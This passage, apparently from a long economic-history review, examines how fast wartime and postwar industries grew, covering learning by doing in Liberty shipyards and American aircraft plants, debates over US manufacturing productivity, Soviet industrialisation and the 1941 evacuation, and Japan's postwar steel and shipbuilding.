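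Capital at Calship arrived in stages. In January and April 1941 the commission approved $9.1 million for fourteen shipways and their supporting facilities, about a third of what it would authorise in total. It approved another $2.8 million for prefabrication buildings and welding equipment in January 1942, after the yard had laid nineteen keels, and $1.9 million for bigger cranes and more welding equipment in June 1942, after fifty keels. Authorised capital and cumulative output therefore rose together, with a correlation of 0.91 between their logarithms. When Thompson fitted Rapping's equation to Calship, the exponent on cumulative output was 0.30. When he replaced cumulative output with authorised capital, the exponent on capital was 0.34. If an equation includes only one of the two, its estimated effect can easily include the effect of the other.

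The early ships were also at an unusual disadvantage because workers built them in unfinished yards. Calship broke ground on its yard in January 1941 and laid the first keel in May. In January 1942, the yard at South Portland, Maine, was building four ships with only three of its seven planned cranes working, and crews were building two of the ships largely by hand welding. The commission's vice-chairman told Congress that a yard took about a year to get going properly. At Calship, the twentieth ship took 157 days, and the twenty-first, begun two weeks later, took 119. Thompson thinks such a sudden drop more likely reflects access to completed shops than gradual learning, and that seems reasonable.

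Finally, shipyards gained some of their speed by sacrificing quality. By June 1946, 103 Liberty ships had suffered fractures that sank or endangered them, and another 291 had suffered less serious ones. Together these ships made up about 15% of the fleet. At Calship, 63 of 306 standard cargo ships eventually cracked. The best-known failure was the *Schenectady*, which broke in two in calm water beside its dock in January 1943. It was a T2 tanker, a different design, as Naval Gazing notes, although Thompson describes it as a Liberty ship.

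Much of the trouble came from design and materials. About half of the serious fractures in Liberty ships started at the square corners of the hatches, where stress concentrated. The steel was too brittle, and because the hulls were welded, a crack could run from one plate into the next instead of stopping at the plate's edge, as it would in a riveted hull. Hasty work also contributed. Some welders, who earned bonuses for speed, laid unmelted metal in the joints and covered it with a thin weld. In early 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated inspections, told yards that early completion mattered more than full durability. This made sense at the time, because the Allies lost 12 million tons of shipping that year and built 11 million.

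Thompson estimated how much the haste affected quality by comparing the direct labour hours spent on each Calship vessel with its later fracture record. Among ships built before the design changes of spring 1943, the chance of a fracture over two and a half years of service was almost zero for a ship that took 1.25 million hours and nearly a third for one that took 350,000. With the new design, the chance at 350,000 hours was about a tenth. He then converted the repairs and lost service caused by fractures into labour hours, and found that they never exceeded 3% of the hours the first ship had taken. By that measure, which leaves out the danger to crews, the yards gave up little quality for their speed.

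### How much is left for learning?

In the 1997 draft, Thompson attributed a 45% fall in Calship's hours to the completion of the yard and a 70% fall to capital, partly offset by a 30% rise from a larger workforce. These rounded figures add up to a fall of 85%, more than the actual 73%. He concluded that there was "no room for learning by doing".

That conclusion is stronger than his method can support. His equation for hours per ship included capital and employment but not cumulative output, so it had no term to capture the effect of experience. Because his capital figures were imprecise, he estimated capital's effect with instrumental variables, a technique that uses stand-ins that move with capital but affect hours in no other way. Cumulative output was one of his stand-ins. If experience itself reduces hours, cumulative output fails that condition, and the estimate attributes the savings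 from experience to capital. The estimated effect looks suspiciously large, since it implies that doubling a yard's capital with the same workforce would have tripled its output.

Thompson also argued that investment did not result from learning, since each expansion followed new orders for ships, after Pearl Harbor or heavy losses at sea. But new orders explain when the money came better than they explain what the yards bought with it, and equipment bought because of experience is a product of learning as well as capital. Kaiser's managers kept altering the Richmond yard during construction as they discovered how much space they needed for steel and large sections, and the commission's vice-chairman went from yard to yard describing what others were doing better.

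The published version of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 2001, *Journal of Political Economy*) makes a more modest claim and gives new estimates of how much learning contributed. The estimated rate of learning changes when the new capital data are included, and part of the measured productivity gain came at the expense of quality. The paper is therefore good evidence that earlier studies misjudged learning by leaving out capital, but not that the shipbuilders learned nothing.

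A related dispute concerns whether yards forgot what they had learned. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple argued in 1990 that they did, and quickly. Studies of this kind replace cumulative output with a stock of experience that wears away:

experience this month = (1 − d) × experience last month + output this month

If d is 20% a month and output is steady, the stock of experience and its benefit stop growing once the stock equals five months' output. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes a summary by the researcher César Hidalgo, who puts Argote and her colleagues' estimate at 15 to 25% a month and Thompson's later one at 3 to 6%. At the higher rates, a yard that stopped building ships would lose half its experience in two to four months, and at the lower ones in one to two years. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, concludes that the rate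 "may well be zero", which is lower than Hidalgo's summary suggests. His data allowed him to control for changes in the mix of ships, which can raise hours even if nobody has forgotten anything. Calship, for instance, built only standard Libertys until April 1943 and then added tankers and Victory ships.

Calship's figures give a rough upper limit on how much experience contributed. If Thompson is right that the first twenty ships were slow because the yard was unfinished, then finishing the yard was enough to bring labor hours per ship down to about 950,000. Between the 21st ship and the 336th, cumulative output doubled four times and hours per ship halved, a fall of 16% per doubling. Besides experience, new cranes, better welding equipment and some careless welding contributed to that halving.

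Even the full fall in labor hours per ship, from 1.735 million to 475,000, would have let the same workforce build only 3.7 times as many ships, but deliveries had risen 36-fold since 1939. Most of the increase must have come from building new yards and hiring people to work in them.

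## Did war production make industry more productive?

Individual aircraft production lines became much more productive during the war, but American manufacturing as a whole probably became less productive. Productivity determines how many more workers and machines a country needs to ramp up production. If output doubles and productivity rises by 40%, the combined input of workers and machines has to grow by only 43%.

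The usual evidence for learning is that hours or costs per unit fall as cumulative output rises. But military buyers favoured plants they expected to deliver quickly, so a plant that was already improving would build more planes. Because of this reverse causation, cumulative output and productivity could rise together even if nobody learned from experience.

*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) found that American aircraft production lines with more experience than others had already been more productive during the previous twelve months. Their relative productivity, if anything, declined in the months afterwards.

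### Using military strategy to isolate demand

Every airframe maker had to file detailed monthly reports with the Army Air Forces. Ilzetzki used the reports from 61 plants, which made 83 models on 204 production lines (counting each model at each plant as one line). The reports list the hours of direct labour in the last plane delivered each month, including work on parts made elsewhere, so a plant could not look more productive by subcontracting. He measured capital by floor space and adjusted it for shift work, so that running the same plant for longer would not count as higher productivity.

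He then looked for changes in demand that were unrelated to a plant's efficiency. Britain needed fighters in 1940 and 1941, and after Pearl Harbor American strategy called for more bombers. Demand for transport planes rose later, with the campaigns in the Pacific and Italy. In August 1943 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, in Germany, beyond the range of their fighter escorts, and 60 of the 376 were lost. Commanders concluded that bombers needed escorts, which increased demand for fighters.

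Ilzetzki predicted each line's monthly output from all other plants' output of the same broad type of aircraft. He then tested whether lines with higher predicted demand became more productive than others over the following year. In the 2023 paper, 1% more demand raised TFP by about a third of a percent.

That figure has changed between versions of *Learning by Necessity*. It was 0.2% in Ilzetzki's 2021 slides and 0.50% in the appendix to the 2024 published version. If the effect held for a doubling of demand, these estimates would imply productivity gains of 15% to 41%.

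The result also depends heavily on the method. Without the adjustment for reverse causation, the published estimate for TFP is 0.015%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If orders simply went to improving plants, the unadjusted estimate would be the higher of the two. Erratic monthly deliveries might hide a real effect, but the gap between the estimates is a reason for caution.

Productivity rose more in plants that were already using their capacity heavily. In the published version, the response was 0.27% in plants with below-median use of capital at the start of the war and 0.50% in the others. The average for all plants should fall between these figures but is also 0.50%, another sign that the estimates are imprecise. At the end of 1942, the median plant was using 52% of the capacity it would have had with its busiest shift working all 168 hours of the week, compared with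 the usual figure of about 35% before and after the war. Utilisation fell during 1943 while output surged, so longer running hours cannot explain the rise in productivity.

### What the aircraft plants changed

A plant with idle machines can fill a large order by running them longer, but one that already runs late shifts has to pay more overtime and wear out its equipment faster. The busier plant therefore has more to gain from a better method. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity".

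The biggest change was the move from hand-fitting to line production. Newspapers and company reports suggest that high demand led only plants already running near capacity to adopt the new methods. These plants also sent more work to subcontractors when demand rose, while plants with spare capacity did not.

Managers also had to keep workers from missing shifts or quitting. Aircraft plants lost about 6% of working hours to absence on average, and the median plant lost nearly 10% in late 1943. About 4% of workers quit each month, and according to one history, the rate was as high as 50% a month at Willow Run. Managers tried to improve morale and working conditions. When demand rose, absence increased less in plants with long workweeks than in other plants.

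Plants had little financial reason to make these changes. Most contracts reimbursed a plant's costs and added a fixed fee for each plane, so savings went to the government. Ilzetzki found no sign that plants achieved their gains by leaving more work to the modification centres, although he knows of no systematic record of aircraft quality. He also could not fully separate the effect of experience from the effect of larger-scale production, because current and cumulative output moved closely together.

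### Experience and the passage of time

Costs can also fall for reasons unrelated to a factory's own output, such as ideas from other industries. Economists usually allow for this by including a time trend, but it is hard to tell apart from experience. If output grows at a constant rate g, cumulative output eventually grows at nearly the same rate, and its logarithm is close to

log(cumulative output) = constant + g × t

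which is itself a time trend. Wartime production is easier to study because it surged, levelled off and then fell.

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) combines 152 monthly series on labour productivity with early and late unit costs for more than 500 military products and with price indices for army contracts. One series covers Ford's M-20 armoured car. Production started in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month in September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour hours needed per car kept falling. That pattern is evidence against the idea that only a high rate of output reduces costs, but it could reflect either accumulated experience or steady improvement over time.

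Across all the data, Lafond and colleagues attribute the fall in costs about equally to experience and to the time trend. Increasing production faster would therefore speed up only part of the decline. The split varied greatly between products. "Experience" here includes practice on the job, research, and any other effort that increased with production.

The equal split is a rough estimate. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer deal with reverse causation less thoroughly than Ilzetzki does. They argue that battlefield needs set demand, which is reasonable for the war effort as a whole. But many of their aircraft series follow one model at one plant, and at that level the military did consider who could deliver. They also explain in the study's *Online Appendix* (2021) that it is unclear whether the official unit costs were already adjusted for inflation, and that they had to estimate how much experience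 manufacturers had before the war.

### Learning in a modern car plant

A peacetime study avoids the problem that wartime plants kept adding equipment. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2012), Levitt, List and Syverson followed nearly 200,000 cars through an assembly plant over one production year. The plant had just introduced a redesigned car and a new production process, but its equipment hardly changed during the year. Defects per car started at about 70 and fell by more than 80% in eight weeks.

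A second shift started seven weeks after the first. Its workers had spent only a week watching the job, but almost from the beginning they made fewer defects than the first shift was making at the time. Much of the knowledge gained must therefore have been in the plant's equipment and organisation rather than in individual workers. Absences had little effect on defects, which also suggests that the plant did not depend much on particular people. If knowledge built up in wartime plants in the same way, they could have kept much of their progress despite high turnover.

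Introducing new variants of the car was more disruptive. The new variants had many more defects at first, and defects also rose on those already in production, even though all the variants were closely related and shared a platform. The study measured quality rather than hours or cost, but it is still strong evidence that a factory can learn quickly and then lose some of its gains when its product changes.

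### Productivity in manufacturing as a whole

During the war, a large part of American industry changed products at once. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that manufacturing total factor productivity (TFP) fell 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, a total of about 11%. The decline averaged 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945, and 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948. TFP had grown about 3% a year between 1929 and 1941.

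Field, an economic historian, mostly blames the sudden change of products. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, cites Field's example of Ford's change from the Model T to the Model A in 1927. Ford had to retool its whole production line, and its output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927. Sales of the Model A reached a million by February 1929.

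The war also cut off most natural rubber and reduced oil supplies to refineries in the Northeast. Producers hoarded scarce materials, and factories stopped and started as parts ran out. Later in the war, workers were scarce as well.

### How both findings can be true

Average productivity can fall even as every product becomes easier to make, if workers move to products that yield less per hour of work. In the following hypothetical economy, factories make only cars and tanks, and prices do not change.

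| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on cars | 90 | 40 |
| Car output per hour | $10.00 | $10.50 |
| Hours spent on tanks | 10 | 60 |
| Tank output per hour | $4.00 | $7.00 |
| Total output | $940 | $840 |
| Output per hour, both products | $9.40 | $8.40 |

Productivity rises 5% in cars and 75% in tanks, but output per hour falls 11% overall. Ilzetzki's method would capture the gains within each line but miss the loss from moving between them. He compares lines with one another, so his estimates leave out the effect of a shortage that hurts all of them equally, and he treats every design change as a new model.

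Measured output per hour in this example depends on the price assigned to a tank, even when the factories do the same work. Suppose a statistician decides that an hour spent on tanks in year 1 was worth as much as an hour spent on cars, and raises the tank price to match. Tank output per hour then goes from $10 to $17.50, and overall output per hour rises 47%, from $10 to $14.70.

Field faces this problem with real weapons, as he acknowledges in his reply to a symposium on his book, *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field 2025). The B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the B-24, but it flew farther, carried more and had a pressurised cabin. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, bomber prices had not risen. If it was worth less, part of the higher price was inflation, and output grew by less than spending did. Market prices could not establish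 how many B-24s a B-29 was worth, because the government was the only buyer.

Field adjusts munitions for inflation using consumer prices, since he thinks the alternatives may be worse. Munitions made up roughly 40% of manufacturing in 1944. If his method understated their volume by about 30%, TFP would not have fallen at all between 1941 and 1944. That error would be large but not absurd, so the wartime figures alone are weak evidence of a decline.

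Field's comparison of 1941 with 1948 is more reliable because factories were mostly making civilian goods in both years. Barely 5% of the defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had occurred by December 1941. Field counts government-owned war plants as capital in 1948, though some may have been of little use by then. If all government-owned plant is left out, TFP still falls by about 0.5% a year, rather than 1.4%.

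### The symposium and the lasting effects

Most symposium contributors accepted much of Field's argument, and Vincent Geloso offered supporting evidence from Canada. Peter Meyer suggested that inexperienced workers may have lowered the workforce's average skill. If so, Field's figures overstate the growth in effective labour and therefore the fall in TFP. Field replied that many of the new workers were well suited to their jobs, and that the change of products had made older workers' experience less valuable. He notes that Robert Gordon, a prominent historian of American growth, remains sceptical.

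Field argues that most of the learning was specific to products such as bombers and Liberty ships, which factories soon stopped making. This argument about lasting effects does not depend on whether productivity fell during the war. Rockoff agrees that few wartime production plans were useful afterwards, but suggests that success made engineers and managers more willing to attempt difficult projects. Both acknowledge that this is hard to test. Ilzetzki found that aircraft plants with large wartime output patented more in the decade after the war, but only if they had been running near capacity.

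## How fast did Soviet industry grow, and how did it survive the move east in 1941?

American factories could switch to weapons quickly because the United States already had the world's largest industry, but the Soviet Union had to build most of its heavy industry first. Soviet steel output more than quadrupled between 1928 and 1940, largely because of new plants, so the Soviet case is better evidence than the American one of how fast a country can add capacity. Germany invaded in June 1941 and soon overran much of the industrial west, but in 1942 the Soviet Union made almost nine times as many tanks as in 1940, even though its economy had shrunk by a third.

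### What the first five-year plans achieved

From 1928 the Soviet government managed the economy through five-year plans, which set output targets for every major industry. The 1928 figures and targets below come from SimpleStudy's revision notes, *The First Three Five Year Plans (AQA A-Level History)*. The 1940 figures come from official statistics in Marxists Internet Archive's *Soviet Industrial Output*.

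| Output (million tonnes) | 1928 | Target for 1932/33 | 1940 | Doubling time in the plan | Doubling time, 1928 to 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 4.0 | 10.4 | 18.3 | 3.6 years | 5.5 years |
| Pig iron | 3.3 | 10.0 | 14.9 | 3.1 years | 5.5 years |
| Coal | 35.4 | 75.0 | 165.9 | 4.6 years | 5.4 years |

Newer industries grew faster, from lower bases. Over the same twelve years, electricity output rose ninefold and machine-tool output twentyfold, which implies doubling times of 3.8 and 2.8 years (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012, *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?*). Tractors and motor vehicles went from 1% of machinery production by value in 1928 to 37% in 1937 (Harrison, 2000, *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955*).

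Some of the early growth was recovery from war and revolution. *Some Details of Growth*, a study of Soviet production data, casts doubt on whether industry had regained its 1913 level by 1928. After 1937, civilian growth nearly stopped. Steel output was already about 18 million tonnes that year, and civilian machinery output fell by roughly a tenth over the next three years as the country rearmed. According to Harrison's *Stalinist Industrialisation and the Test of War*, munitions output rose 70-fold between 1928 and 1941, doubling about every two years, while civilian industry grew only 2.6-fold.

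The first plan failed as a timetable. Hunter, in *The Overambitious First Soviet Five-Year Plan*, compared its targets with results for whole sectors.

| Output in 1933 (1928 = 100) | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 353 | 155 |
| Industry | 236 | 149 (Western estimate) or 213 (official) |
| Transport and communications | 183 | 222 |
| Agriculture | 155 | 82 |

Transport exceeded its target for bad reasons. Upheaval in the countryside led huge numbers of people to travel, and a backlog of unshipped freight clogged the railways for years.

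Hunter also tested whether the plan could have worked if nothing had gone wrong. He assumed, as the planners did, that a sector's capital at the start of each year limited what it could produce. The planners wanted industry to have 2.4 times as much capital after five years, but the largest projects took up to seven years to complete and used steel and labour without producing anything until then. Hunter concluded that the country could not have met all the targets together, even on the planners' own generous assumptions. *Starting Positions*, a chapter on Soviet growth strategy, lists among these assumptions five years without a serious crop failure, more foreign credit, and sharp improvements in costs and crop yields.

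When the government declared the plan complete at the end of 1932, most of the large projects were unfinished. Many started producing during the second plan, from 1933 to 1937.

### Where the labour and machines came from

Planners made room for investment by holding down consumption. Under the first plan, household consumption was to fall from 76% of final output to 57%, while fixed investment rose from 14% to 26%. By the mid-1930s, 85% of industrial investment went to producer goods (machines, materials and arms), according to Harrison's *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (2000). The stock of plant and equipment in machine-building and metallurgy grew more than eightfold between 1928 and 1940.

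To feed the growing cities, the state forced peasants to merge their land and animals into collective farms, which had to deliver grain on the state's terms. Macmillan's *The Five-Year Plans* reports that grain output barely rose during the first plan, and that collective farms made no substantial financial contribution to industry in those years. This counts against the usual explanation that collectivisation was forced saving, in which peasants ate less so that the state could feed construction workers and export grain to pay for machines. Between 1929 and 1933 the number of horses, cattle, sheep and goats fell by at least half. With so few horses left, planners had to raise their tractor target quickly, so part of the increase in tractor production only replaced lost animals.

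Workers moved out of farming, whose share of the labour force fell from 74% in 1928 to 54% in 1940. In 1940, a farm worker produced about a third as much as other workers, according to *The Soviet Union* (Harrison, 1998). If that ratio had been constant since 1928, the move out of farming alone would have raised average output per worker by about a quarter.

Foreign technology sped up Soviet industrialization. Western specialists helped build the Stalingrad Tractor Plant, as a Saylor Academy course describes, and American engineers worked on Magnitogorsk, a steel town in the Urals meant to rival the largest American producers. Ford supplied designs and technical help for the car works at Gorky. Soviet tractor factories first made a version of Ford's Fordson, then a version of the International, an American tractor that was twice as heavy and powerful. Copying proven designs is much easier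 than inventing them, but the Soviet Union needed export earnings to buy the equipment, and the Great Depression reduced those earnings.

Industrialization caused immense suffering. The state deported peasants it classed as kulaks, or rich farmers, and kept demanding grain when there was too little to eat. In 1932 and 1933 famine struck Ukraine, Kazakhstan and other farming regions. Most estimates of the death toll are between about five and nine million. Living standards also fell in the cities, where average living space per person shrank from 5.4 to 4.7 square metres during the first five-year plan.

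### Why official growth was too high

The official index of industrial production rose 6.5-fold between 1928 and 1940, which means output doubled about every four and a half years. Two leading Western estimates put the increase at 3.1-fold and 3.2-fold, or a doubling about every seven years. For the whole economy, the official figure was a 5.1-fold increase, while Western estimates were close to twofold.

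According to Harrison, Western economists mostly rejected the idea that Soviet statisticians simply made up the numbers. The official figures still overstated growth, partly because those for 1928 left out small workshops, which later declined. Including the workshops reduces official industrial growth between 1928 and 1937 from 4.5-fold to 3.7-fold.

Prices were another problem. Statisticians valued output at 1926/27 prices. For products introduced later, they used the price at introduction, which reflected the high cost of small-scale production and any inflation since 1926/27. Planners told factories to remove the inflation, but managers had an incentive to keep prices high because their targets were in rubles.

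Suppose a factory makes 100 ploughs in 1928, at 10 rubles each. In 1932, when the general price level has doubled, it starts making tractors at 600 rubles each. By 1937 it makes 100 ploughs and ten tractors a year. A plough now costs 30 rubles, while mass production has cut the price of a tractor to 300.

| Prices used | Output in 1928 (rubles) | Output in 1937 (rubles) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
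| Official: ploughs at 10, tractors at 600 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 7-fold |
| Early prices without inflation: ploughs at 10, tractors at 300 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4-fold |
| 1937 prices: ploughs at 30, tractors at 300 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 2-fold |

Hidden inflation explains the difference between sevenfold and fourfold growth. The difference between fourfold and twofold comes from the Gerschenkron effect, as in the earlier example of engines and pumps.

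Estimates of real growth in machinery output vary just as much. By the American economist Richard Moorsteen's estimates, Soviet output of civilian machinery rose 18-fold between 1928 and 1937 at 1928 prices, 9-fold at 1937 prices and 5.5-fold at 1955 prices. Harrison therefore warns against assuming that the lowest estimate is the most reliable. He finds that the official growth figure for machinery in this period was, if anything, too low. The official figure for industry as a whole was still too high, because the statistics kept valuing old products, mostly consumer goods, at 1926/27 prices as actual prices rose. In 1937, heavy industry, including machinery and arms, made up 50% of industrial output at plan prices but 35% at current wholesale prices.

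### Did the policy raise long-run growth?

In *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Robert Allen ranks the Soviet Union just behind Japan among the developing economies of the twentieth century. He credits planned, state-owned industry for the country's high investment and rising consumption per person, but in *Farm to Factory* (2003) he finds that collectivisation did little for growth.

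In *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?*, Cheremukhin, Golosov, Guriev and Tsyvinski ask whether people would have been better off if the trends of Tsarist Russia had continued. They fit a growth model to data from 1885 to 1913 and project it forward. The model includes barriers that kept workers on farms and a lack of competition in industry. They then estimate what distortions a market economy would have needed to produce the Soviet results. In the full paper, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2013) conclude that Stalin's policies caused a loss equal to 24% of consumption between 1928 and 1940, and a gain of 16% after 1941. For someone born in 1928, the net result was a loss of 1%, before counting political repression.

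These estimates depend on how fast a hypothetical Tsarist economy would have grown, and a slightly different assumption could turn a 1% loss into a gain. A calculation based on consumption also leaves out military benefits. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the paper, calls the heavy industry at Magnitogorsk a priceless asset in World War II.

### Moving the factories

Before the war, most Soviet arms plants were in the west and south. Soviet leaders had spent heavily on preparing for war but refused to consider that an enemy might advance deep into the country, so officials had to improvise the evacuation. Two days after the invasion, the government set up a council to decide which factories should move and where. Crews dismantled the machines, sent them east with many of the workers who ran them, and destroyed what they could not take.

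Some of the equipment went into existing factories and some to new sites. Stockholm School of Economics' *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance* includes a photograph of machines that crews installed outdoors before the walls were built. The evacuation moved 1,523 large enterprises involved in defence production, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*. Between 17 and 25 million civilians also left, mainly for the Urals, western Siberia and Central Asia. The first wave lasted until December 1941, and the second came in the summer and autumn of 1942.

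Industrial output fell in the last months of 1941, while many machines were in transit. Some factories restarted quickly. *Soviet Industry*, a newspaper report from October 1941, describes a large plant that left Kiev within three days of receiving the order and was already producing more at its new site. Wartime correspondents saw only what the authorities let them see, so that plant was probably not typical. Total Soviet war production is better evidence of the recovery, and it was within 5% of its peak by the last quarter of 1942, a year after the first wave of evacuation ended.

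That is much faster than the American record for new plants. The evacuated factories already had machines, designs and experienced workers, and mainly lacked buildings, power and transport links. Their recovery suggests that obtaining equipment and learning to use it delay a new factory more than constructing the building does.

### More weapons from a smaller economy

The weapons figures in the next table come from Harrison's comparison of Soviet and German production, and the rest from Harrison's reconstruction of Soviet GNP at prewar prices. The industry, agriculture and GNP rows are indices with 1940 set at 100.

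| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and self-propelled guns (thousands) | 2.8 | 6.6 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 29.0 |
| Combat aircraft (thousands) | 8.3 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 |
| Guns (thousands) | 15 | 41 | 128 | 130 | 122 |
| Defence industry | 100 | 160 | 369 | 455 | 498 |
| Civilian industry | 100 | 88 | 40 | 43 | 51 |
| Agriculture | 100 | 63 | 39 | 44 | 65 |
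| GNP | 100 | 86 | 66 | 73 | 87 |
| Defence spending as a share of GNP | 17% | 28% | 61% | 61% | 53% |

Between 1940 and 1942, Soviet output of tanks and guns doubled about every eight months, close to the average growth rate of American munitions production up to 1943. Output of combat aircraft took about 17 months to double.

War production in the United States grew partly because total output grew, but Soviet total output fell, so every extra weapon took resources from something else. The resources left after defence spending, including imports, shrank by about 65% between 1940 and 1942, partly because of the loss of territory. The number of farm workers fell from 49 million to 24 million, and by 1943 shops and markets had only a little over a third as many goods to sell as in 1940.

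Official statistics understated the growth in weapons production. Weapons became cheaper as factories learned to mass-produce them, and new models entered the index at these lower prices, so they counted for too little relative to the models they replaced. In the official index, defence output in 1944 was 3.1 times its 1940 level. Harrison estimates 3.9 times at constant prewar prices. The table shows fivefold growth because it measures value added, which excludes materials bought from other industries.

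### Few models in long runs

The Soviet army accepted less variety and less frequent improvements in exchange for large numbers of cheap, robust weapons. In early 1944 Soviet factories were making six types of tank and other armoured vehicle and five types of artillery, while German factories were making 18 types of armoured vehicle and 26 of artillery. Between 1941 and 1945 Soviet plants built nearly 143,000 aircraft of only 23 models, including more than 15,000 Il-2 ground-attack planes at a single factory. The eight largest production runs accounted for three-fifths of the aircraft, but the other 62 averaged only about 900 planes each.

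The T-34 medium tank is the best-known example of simplification. Factories replaced machined parts with castings, welded hulls automatically and left surfaces rough where finish did not affect performance. Nikolai Voznesensky, who headed Soviet planning, reported after the war that each tank took 8,000 hours of labour in 1941 and 3,700 in 1943. Soviet officials were keen to claim such gains, but broader data are consistent with them. Harrison estimates that value added per hour in engineering and metalworking almost doubled between 1940 and 1943. The defence industry's workforce grew from 1.8 million in 1940 to 2.9 million in 1944, while value added per worker tripled.

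Harrison argues that mass production explains why the Soviet Union made four times as many tanks as Germany in 1942. The two countries had similar numbers of industrial workers, and German workers were more productive before the war. He also considers resources and prewar preparation, and settles on mass production by elimination. Other differences may have mattered too, since Germany built 244 submarines that year while the Soviet Union completed only 19 major naval vessels. But the large difference in the number of models the two countries made supports his argument, as does the fall of a quarter in German munitions output per worker between 1939 and 1941.

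The wartime efficiency did not carry over to peacetime. Value added per hour in Soviet industry as a whole fell 35% between 1944 and 1946, to well below its 1940 level. Some of that fall reflects the high prewar prices Harrison used to value weapons. The fall also fits Field's view that wartime learning applied mainly to products that factories stopped making when the war ended.

### Lend-Lease and the limits of mobilisation

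By 1942 the Soviet government had moved so many people and materials into the war effort that it risked a collapse of the civilian economy. Weapons production depended on coal, steel, railways and food, but output of steel and fuel had fallen as sharply as output of consumer goods. Many people starved far from the front. About 26.6 million Soviet people died in the war, including about 8.7 million in the armed forces.

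Lend-Lease eased the pressure by supplying American trucks, locomotives, aluminium, aviation fuel, machine tools and food as well as weapons. Harrison puts net imports, most of them Allied aid, at nearly zero in 1941, 5% of GNP in 1942 and 10% in both 1943 and 1944. Tank and gun production had therefore almost reached its wartime peak before most of the aid arrived. Aid's share of GNP may still understate its importance, because a small quantity of aluminium or aviation fuel is worth far more than its price if aircraft can't be built or flown without it.

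Aid also allowed some workers to return to civilian production. Harrison estimates that 52% of the working population served in the armed forces or worked for the war at home in 1942, including those who supplied food and materials to arms factories. That share fell to 42% in 1943, even though the army grew and aircraft production rose by more than a third.

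## How did Japan and South Korea build heavy industry after 1950?

Once Japanese steelmakers had recovered from World War II, their output doubled about every five years until 1973. Soviet steel output had grown nearly as fast between 1928 and 1940, but Japan sustained its pace for twenty years in peacetime, mostly through private companies. South Korea started later, and its main steel company expanded its capacity eightfold in under eight years. Both countries bought foreign machines and learned foreign methods, so their growth is evidence of how fast heavy industry can expand when others have already worked out how to build it.

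### Recovery and new growth in Japan

Japanese steel output peaked at about 7.7 million tonnes in 1943 and fell to 0.56 million in 1946. Coal was desperately short. Iron and steel works produced a fifth of what they had scheduled in the last three months of 1945, according to Nippon Sangyo Keizai Shimbun's *Outlook for the Iron and Steel Industries* (1946). Steel output passed its wartime peak in about 1953. Growth before then was mainly recovery, because steelmakers could restart plants and rehire people who already knew the work.

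Japan's shipyards took slightly longer to pass their wartime peak of about 1.7 million gross tons (a measure of a ship's internal volume), set in 1944. In 1956 Japan launched 1.75 million gross tons, more than twice as much as in 1955, and overtook Britain as the world's largest shipbuilder, according to *Japan’s Shipbuilding*, a newspaper item in Papers Past based on Lloyd's Register figures.

| Japanese output | Start | End | Growth factor | Doubling time |
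|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, recovery, 1946 to 1953 (million tonnes) | 0.56 | 7.7 | 14 | 1.9 years |
| Steel, new growth, 1953 to 1973 | 7.7 | 119 | 15 | 5.1 years |
| Ships, recovery, 1950 to 1956 (million gross tons) | 0.35 | 1.75 | 5 | 2.6 years |
| Ships, new growth, 1956 to 1974 | 1.75 | 16.9 | 10 | 5.5 years |

The last figure comes from Papers Past's *JAPAN TOP SHIPBULDER*, which also puts Japan's share of world output in 1974 at just over half. The figure is for 1974 rather than 1973 because yards were still filling orders taken before the oil crisis.

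Steel output doubled every 3.5 years on average between 1946 and 1973, but this overstates the pace of new construction because some of the growth came from restarting old plants. Steel also grew faster than the rest of the economy. Industrial production tripled between 1962 and 1975, doubling about every eight years. GDP per person grew 7.6% a year between 1945 and 1973, doubling about every nine and a half years, according to an overview of postwar industrial policy by RIETI, a Japanese government research institute.

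### Did priority production work?

Coal supplied 62% of Japan's energy in 1937, according to *Assessing and restoring natural resources in post-conflict peacebuilding*. Steelworks could not run without coal, and mines needed steel for rails, supports and machinery, so a shortage of either worsened the shortage of the other.

At the end of 1946 the Japanese government adopted a policy called priority production, which it carried out over the next two years. Officials sent scarce materials to coal and steel ahead of other industries. More coal was supposed to let steelworks make more steel, which would help mines dig more coal. A new state bank sold bonds to the central bank and lent the money to the favoured firms.

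Steel output began to rise in early 1947, soon after the policy took effect. Coal output was already rising and continued to rise. Textile production fell in 1947 as resources went elsewhere, and the central bank's bond purchases worsened already severe inflation. RIETI's overview credits the policy with reviving steel and suggests that the steel helped keep coal production growing.

Miwa and Ramseyer (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Economic Controls*, deny that the priority production programme raised coal or steel output. The timing of the recovery doesn't show whether the programme caused it, because steelworks with idle furnaces might have recovered anyway as mining improved. Okazaki (2026), in *Recovery and Transition of the Japanese Economy after World War II*, finds that the controls weakened coal companies' incentives to become more productive, especially for those that were initially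 the most productive. These companies improved after Japan moved to a market economy. Even if priority production sped up the recovery, it did so by moving resources between industries, and it ended years before steel output passed its wartime peak.

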